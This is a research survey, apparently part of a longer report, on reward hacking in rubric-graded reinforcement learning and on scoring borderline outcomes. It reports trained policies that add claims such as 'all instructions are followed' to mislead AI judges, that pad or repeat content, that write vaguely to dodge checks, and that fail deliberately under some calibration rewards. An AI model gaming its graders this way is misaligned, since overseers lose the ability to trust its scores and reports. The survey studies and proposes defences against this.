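In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how undeserved credit grows during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) grading its answers against yes/no criteria. Every 25 steps, three leading models checked the criteria that the policy had just begun to pass. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

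With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain.

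The wrong credits, more than 53,000 in all, fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the judge treated something implied or missing as if the response had stated it. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted something too loosely related to the criterion, often because it was on the same topic, as with the sentence about fuel costs. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

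*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same divergence with an 8-billion-parameter model. On HealthBench-Hard, the score from the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. A constant excess of generosity in GPT-4o-mini would not explain that decline. GPT-4o-mini's errors were also almost all too lenient, since it rejected a criterion that the stronger judge accepted in at most 3.1% of cases.

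Yang and colleagues attribute the exploitation partly to generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that recur across many prompts, so a trick that satisfies one of them is rewarded repeatedly. Late in training, responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. To prevent any trick from being rewarded every time, they leave a random 30–50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step.

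Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. By the end of the science run, that judge accepted 55.9% of the criteria that asked for comparisons, up from 41.9%. The gain was smaller for criteria that asked for examples, from 59.5% to 63.4%. The best scores reached during training changed much less, so the method mainly slows the later decline in scores.

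In both studies, the independent scores come from AI models. Mahmoud and colleagues did check their panel against medical and science experts, and the panel agreed with the experts about as well as human graders agree with one another.

### Persuading the judge

A policy can gain credit by claiming success in its responses. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on following complex instructions, the reward was 1 only if the judge marked every criterion as met. In early experiments, the policy misled the judge by adding lines such as "all instructions are followed". The researchers added two criteria to detect such tricks and report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

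*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants weaknesses of this kind in an environment called CHERRL. One judge scores the response against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 if it finds a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a blessing. Recording the two scores separately shows when the policy starts to exploit the bonus. This happened in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. After training on HealthBench with a bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on that benchmark, below both the untrained model (42.8) and one trained without the bonus (47.4).

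The policy exploited a feature sooner if, early in training, that feature appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones. The policy may therefore easily discover empty mentions of a finding, because good summaries also contain sentences that introduce a topic.

A judge can also fill a gap in the response from its own knowledge of the answer. For example, a judge that can see the report may read "12%" into a sentence that gives no figure. To prevent this in tasks about images, Yu and colleagues hide the image from the judge. For checkable criteria, they also hide the correct answer from the model that extracts values from the response. In their audits, hiding this information and checking the extracted values with a program reduced undeserved credit without making the scoring less accurate.

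Mentioning a topic without saying anything substantive about it is less conspicuous than self-praise. *PReMISE* (2026), a paper on rubrics for AI judges, lists nine warning signs of exploitation, including deliberate vagueness throughout a response to avoid verifiable claims. The list does not show how often policies do this.

### Rewards for quantity and repetition

A policy can earn credit by adding material until some of it counts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained reward models that write a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. At first, they rewarded recall, the share of a human critic's points that also appeared in the model's critique. The model learned to make too many points, since an extra point might match one of the human's and wasn't penalized if it didn't. Its training reward rose while its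 benchmark results got worse.

They then switched to a measure that also penalizes points the human did not make. After longer training, the model began to repeat points, so they told the judge to check for repetition first.

Many rubrics share the feature that the first model exploited. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. When their panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the response of the policy trained on the medical domain with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale after training, while conciseness fell by 2.91. A more accurate judge would not fix this, because the rubric includes too little about what to avoid.

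In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories. When the reward was an absolute score for each story, the model repeated phrases more often and occasionally inserted non-English words. They compared this reward with a pairwise one, the share of the other stories in its group that a story beats. They tried each reward with the whole rubric from the start and with criteria added one at a time. The table shows how often each trained model's stories beat the untrained model's, as judged by GPT-5.2.

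| Use of the rubric | Absolute scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Criteria added one at a time | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Pairwise rewards did much better. One reason may be that absolute scores approach their maximum and stop distinguishing between stories, whereas a comparison still ranks one above the other. If four summaries all allude to the fuel costs, a comparison can still favor the least vague. But pairwise rewards alone did not prevent the loss of variety, which also occurred when the model trained on the whole rubric from the start.

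On health questions, with criteria added one at a time, absolute scores and comparisons gave similar gains over the untrained model (13.4% and 14.6%). Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as listing all side effects, are easier to verify than story criteria such as "a clear plot structure". This is some evidence that absolute scores work worse with vague criteria, although stories and health advice differ in many other ways.

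### Whether yes/no marks are safer

Avoiding partial marks does not reliably prevent undeserved credit, such as marks for an empty sentence. Mahmoud, Yang, and Fan and Yoon all observed undeserved credit with yes/no marks, and *AdvancedIF* reports it with an all-or-nothing reward. These findings support much of the argument that yes/no marks are just as easy to exploit as partial marks because a lenient judge rounds borderline cases up.

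A simple calculation shows why leniency matters. Suppose a plainly stated finding always earns 1.

| Marks | Expected credit for the empty sentence | Extra credit for stating the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, judge accepts 10% of such sentences | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Yes/no, judge accepts 80% of such sentences | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Three levels, judge gives 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Yes/no marks discourage a sentence that alludes to the finding without stating it more than three-level marks do only if the judge rejects it more than half the time. If one summary in a group of four states the finding and the others only allude to it, three-level marks give the first an advantage of +1.73. If a yes/no judge passes all four, the policy gets no training signal from the group.

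Telling the judge to be strict may not be enough. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed their judges to mark a criterion as met only if the response satisfied every part of it, but partly met criteria still accounted for the largest group of errors.

The choice of scale still matters because an accurate judge would give the empty sentence 0 with yes/no marks and a strict rule for borderline cases, but 0.5 with three-level marks. Better judges make persuasion harder on either scale, but they do not stop a policy from earning half marks for borderline mentions on the three-level scale. To prevent this, the developer has to lower the credit for a borderline mention to its value to the client, which is close to 0 here.

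Nobody appears to have trained otherwise identical policies with yes/no, three-level and continuous marks on the same vague criteria. The closest comparison comes from Wang and colleagues' study of critiques, where a second model predicted the quality of critiques that had no human critique to match. Training on its continuous predictions gave an average accuracy of 55.5% on seven benchmarks, compared with 54.7% when they were rounded to 0 or 1. One benchmark accounts for nearly two-thirds of the difference. The second model was trained on pass/fail labels for critique quality, so its intermediate predictions reflected uncertainty about whether a critique would pass, not partial success.

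### Separating vagueness from judge error

None of these studies shows how much of the exploitation comes from vague criteria and how much from mistakes by the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues count a credit as wrong only when the whole panel rejects it, which excludes cases on which careful judges disagree. Some of the credits they count may also be matters of interpretation. In the Thai bar exam study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, one disputed essay contained the substance of the decisive section without naming it, and two examiners gave it high marks. If naming the section was essential, they treated something implicit as explicit, but both were trained graders who thought the essay deserved those marks.

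Some criteria leave unclear what would count as a mistake. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an OpenAI rubric for political bias that refers to "legitimate viewpoints". Political traditions disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate, so an AI judge has to choose an interpretation before it can apply the criterion.

An experiment could vary vagueness and judge error separately. It would pair a vague criterion with a precise one for the same content, such as "mentions the finding on fuel costs" and "states by how much fuel costs fell". A panel of people would mark each response as meeting the criterion, failing it, or open to either verdict. Researchers would train some policies with a judge that closely matches the panel, and others with the same judge plus a planted error, as in CHERRL, at the same rate for vague and precise criteria.

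Within each condition, separate policies would train on yes/no, three-level and continuous marks, with several runs of each. The yes/no judge would need a fixed rule for responses that the panel thinks could either pass or fail. Running the experiment with both a strict and a lenient rule would test the claim that leniency makes yes/no marks as exploitable as graded ones. People who see only the summary would answer questions about the report, to measure the summary's usefulness independently of the rubric.

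If vagueness alone can cause exploitation, policies trained on vague criteria with the accurate judge should shift toward borderline responses while readers' answers stop improving. If judge error is the cause, the decline should appear only with the planted error, and about equally for vague and precise criteria. Both effects could also occur together, or vague wording could make a given judge error easier to exploit.

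A simpler version of the experiment could use the criterion "about 200 words", with a program to count the words. A second reward for covering more findings would give the policy a reason to write longer summaries. The researchers could then see whether lengths settle in the borderline region under a sloping reward and just below the limit under a step reward. This version would test only for settling in the borderline region, because persuasive wording can't make the program miscount.

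## Other ways to treat a borderline outcome

Instead of giving the 230-word summary a fraction of the reward, a developer can rewrite the criterion, pass or fail the summary based on how harmful a mistake would be, leave the summary out of training, or reward the model for pointing out that it may be too long. Most of these options still need a threshold or other number, but that number can be easier to justify than 0.5.

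### Sharper specifications

The easiest change is to replace "about 200 words" with "at most 220 words", which a program can check. This works best when the summary's intended use determines the limit, as the column width does for the newsletter editor. Otherwise 220 is no better than 215 or 225, and the new rule can reject a summary the client would have liked.

If a vague criterion has no natural scale, a developer can replace it with checkable ones. For example, instead of asking whether a text is "engaging", graders could check whether it opens with a question, addresses the reader, and has no sentence longer than 25 words. They would then agree almost always, but a dull text can meet all three criteria. Guerdan and colleagues give a similar example, a guideline that counts a comment as derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has a definite label, but the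 labels are misleading if the list is bad. Before adopting such a rule, a developer can ask people to judge a few hundred texts by the original criterion and see how often the rule gives the same verdict.

Precise measures can also change what people care about. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of American law schools. Applicants used to compare the schools' missions and work out what they wanted from a legal education, but once one ranking dominated, they could rely on it instead. A developer who has written "at most 220 words" may likewise stop asking how long a summary its readers need.

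### Passing, failing or asking a person

If a grader has to pass or fail an outcome, the costs of the two possible mistakes determine the threshold. Suppose passing a failure costs 4 and failing a success costs 1, and let $p$ be the probability that the outcome is a success. Passing it has an expected cost of $4(1-p)$ and failing it has an expected cost of $p$, so the grader should pass it only if

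$$4(1-p) < p, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 0.8$$

With fifty equally likely limits from 205 to 254 words, this rule passes summaries of up to 214 words. If the harms of the two errors are swapped, the threshold is 0.2 and the rule passes summaries of up to 244 words. The cutoff is still sharp, but it is based on how harmful each error is.

The rule makes most sense if "success" is something observable, such as the client accepting the summary. It suits final decisions, such as whether to merge a code change. It is less suitable for training because outcomes with probabilities of 0.81 and 1 earn the same reward.

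The grader can also send doubtful cases to a person. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the idea of declining to answer below a cost threshold to a 1970 result by C. K. Chow. If a review costs 0.3 and always finds the right answer, it is worthwhile whenever both automatic verdicts have an expected cost above 0.3, which is when $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.925. A review that costs more than 0.8 is never worthwhile.

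When a criterion is vague, a borderline case should go to someone with the authority to decide it, such as the client. A reviewer can look up a percentage that hasn't been checked, but can't look up whether 230 words counts as "about 200". If the grader records the decision as a rule, it can settle many later cases.

### Penalties for disagreement

A developer with several graders can lower the reward when they disagree:

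$$r = \bar{x} - k\,s$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the graders' mean score, $s$ is the standard deviation of their scores, and $k$ sets the size of the penalty. With $k = 0.5$, if five graders give a summary 1 and the other five give it 0, it gets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If all ten give it 0.5, it keeps the full 0.5.

The penalty is most useful against responses that exploit one grader's weakness. Suppose four reward models give one response 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and all give another 0.45. Both responses average 0.45, but with $k = 1$ the first gets about 0.19 and the second keeps 0.45. A single reward model that outputs a variance could also supply $s$, though Fang and colleagues showed that preference data alone cannot identify that variance.

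With yes/no votes, the formula can score a response that some graders accept below one that every grader rejects. If one grader in ten accepts a response, its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.3, so with $k = 0.5$ it scores −0.05, while a response that everyone rejects scores 0. Setting negative scores to 0 fixes this.

The formula also lowers the reward for a good answer to a question people reasonably disagree about, so it can train a policy to give bland answers. It doesn't correct errors that all the graders share. If every response to a prompt is equally controversial, the penalty cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

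### Drawing lots

Instead of paying a fraction $d$, a grader can pay 1 with probability $d$ and 0 otherwise. In the plain policy gradient, where the raw reward multiplies the direction of the update, the expected update is the same:

$$\bigl[d \cdot 1 + (1-d)\cdot 0\bigr]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Subtracting the group's mean preserves the equality, because the mean is also a sum of rewards multiplied by constants. But the lottery adds noise, since its reward has a variance of $d(1-d)$, or 0.25 at $d = 0.5$, while a fixed fraction has none. Even the average of a hundred independent draws at $d = 0.5$ has a standard deviation of 0.05.

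Dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks the equality because the lottery changes the divisor as well as the reward. In a group with three failures, a half-successful response that gets a reward of 0.5 has an advantage of +1.73. With a lottery, half the time its reward is 1 and its advantage is also +1.73. The other half, its reward is 0, so all four rewards are equal and its advantage is 0. Its average advantage is +0.87. The table gives the same comparison for other groups of four.

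| Other responses in the group | Advantage when paid 0.5 | Average advantage with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Three failures | +1.73 | +0.87 |
| One success, two failures | +0.30 | +0.21 |
| Three successes | −1.73 | −0.87 |

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, derive the general result for groups with only two different rewards. If a share $\rho$ of the responses gets the higher reward, their advantage is

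$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

The sizes of the two rewards do not appear in the formula, whereas a lottery gives a borderline attempt among three failures an average advantage of $1.73\,d$. For the program that prints "0" and gets a partial reward of 0.02, a lottery would cut the average advantage from 1.73 to about 0.03. A lottery can restore the proportions that GRPO removes, but it adds noise. Removing the division restores them without the noise, so the lottery is mainly useful when the training software accepts only rewards of 0 and 1. The draws can also produce inconsistent verdicts on similar summaries, which Williams's method of arbitrary but consistent choices avoids.

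### Cases left out and scores given as ranges

A developer can remove borderline responses from training altogether. Under GRPO, this is like giving each one a reward equal to the mean of the others in its group, which would make its advantage 0. The implied credit therefore depends on the other responses. It is one third if they are one success and two failures, 1 if they are three successes, and 0 if they are three failures.

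Exclusion is easiest to defend when the task is faulty. In a January 2026 update to its test suite, METR (2026) changed or removed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, models could easily hack the reward, or the scoring had errors. But a developer who drops every unclear case may lose the ones that matter most. Guerdan and colleagues reject dropping unclear cases when judging harmful content, a task many people consider inherently subjective.

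A developer can keep the removed borderline outcomes in a file and use them to revise the specification. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how researchers who sort interview passages into themes similarly put awkward passages in a temporary "miscellaneous" group and later use them to revise the themes.

An evaluation can also report a range of possible success rates, like the bounds on true performance described earlier. If a model has 60 clear successes and 15 borderline outcomes on 100 tasks, its success rate is between 60% and 75%. If another model's range is 66–70%, the test does not determine which model is better. For an individual outcome, a response set can list every acceptable verdict.

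The width of the range depends on which cases the evaluator calls borderline. Guerdan and colleagues suggest sorting items by how much raters agree and treating those below a chosen level of agreement as having more than one correct answer, which brings back a threshold. A policy update also needs a single number, so a developer who trains on ranges still has to pick a point in each range, such as the lower end if they want to be cautious.

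### Thresholds in published results

Published results often include only a success rate, even when the graders gave fractional scores. METR's time horizon, a widely cited measure of AI progress, is an example. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

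Some of the tasks have continuous scores. Kwa and colleagues convert these to pass or fail with a separate threshold for each task, chosen to represent human performance. In one set of tasks, the threshold is the target score that the human participants were trying to reach. In RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine learning research, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. They then fit a curve for the probability of success:

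$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\bigr)$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a human, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the probability of success declines as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, that probability is 0.5.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated the horizons from the continuous scores. This gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours, compared with METR's pass/fail figure of about 55 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The analysis differed slightly between the two calculations, so the pass/fail threshold may not explain the whole gap.

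Kwa and colleagues think continuous scores extract more information from the eight-hour tasks but overstate the horizon of recent models. Suppose an agent scores 0.5 on all eight attempts at a task with a human threshold of 0.8. It never reaches the threshold, so its pass rate is 0. Its average continuous score is 0.5, the same as that of an agent that succeeds fully on four attempts and fails completely on the other four.

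The pass/fail method has the opposite weakness, since a small improvement near the threshold can look like a large one. In a March analysis of its method, METR (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when the publicly available tasks were excluded, mainly because of its RE-Bench results. On one of those tasks, the pass rate had risen from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. That change could reflect a large gain in the underlying score or a small one that crossed the threshold.

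Other choices matter about as much. METR estimates that task selection often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Grading errors matter more for horizons at higher success rates. METR (2026) warned in January that if faulty tasks or labels kept all models' success rates at 98%, their estimated 99% horizons would all be zero.

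*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of how well agents use computers, sets a stricter threshold. It counts a task as complete only if the partial score is 1.00, which requires meeting every checkpoint. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than about 2 hours 43 minutes. The threshold could explain part of such a decline. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each checkpoint, it completes 60% of tasks with ten checkpoints but only 21% of those with thirty. Publishing the average partial score next to the completion rate would help readers tell an agent that nearly finishes long tasks from one that barely starts them.

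### Rewards for admitting doubt

A model can also report doubt about the outcome, so the grader doesn't have to deal with it alone. Binary grading discourages this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, abstaining is never the best choice, because even a wild guess might be right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use binary grading.

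One proposal is to state a confidence target $t$ in the prompt and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a deduction of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For a target of 0.8, the deduction is 4. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - 4(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if $p > 0.8$. This is the earlier rule for false passes, except that the model decides whether to answer.

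Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* how the choice of scoring can reverse a ranking. On a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because GPT-5-mini often abstained, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model.

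Stating the rule does not ensure that a model follows it. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models, which abstained more as the target rose. But Moon points out that at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by never answering. In Moon's own experiments on 12 versions of small open models, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a target of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the offer to abstain rather than to the target.

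Training can help one model follow different targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and He and colleagues blame the division by the standard deviation, which usually hides the size of the deduction. They removed the division and scaled down the rewards for high targets so that the largest deductions would not dominate training. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

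Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence $q$ along with its answer. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

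A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers.

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
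| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On six other tests the error fell by more than half but remained substantial, so calibration carries over only partly to new kinds of question. Calibration also remains a problem for stronger models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

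Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that a weight above 1 on the squared error can reward a model more for failing deliberately than for trying. With a weight of 2, a model with a 40% chance of being right receives at most 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average. It can receive 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. Tan and colleagues observed this behavior in training with rewards that permit it, while rewards that rule it out in theory were resistant to it in practice.

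Damani and colleagues' reward is exactly the sum of the scores from Kalai and colleagues' rule over all confidence targets, with a weight of $2(1-t)$ on each target $t$. In this sum, a model that states a confidence of 0.7 is treated as answering at every target below 0.7 and abstaining at every higher one.

The theory assumes that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. When a task asks for a summary of "about 200 words", the model can only learn to predict whether the grader will pass it. If the grader always passes summaries of 230 words, the model should state a confidence of 1, however unclear the criterion is. If the grader passes half of them, the model should state 0.5, as it would for a figure it had not checked.

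A specific statement is more useful to the client, such as "This summary is 30 words over the target, and I did not check the fuel figure." A program can verify the word count, and a reviewer can verify the statement about the fuel figure. The grader would have to penalize unfounded warnings as well as missing ones, or the policy could attach the same warning to everything it writes. The model could also ask the client how strict the limit is before it starts writing.
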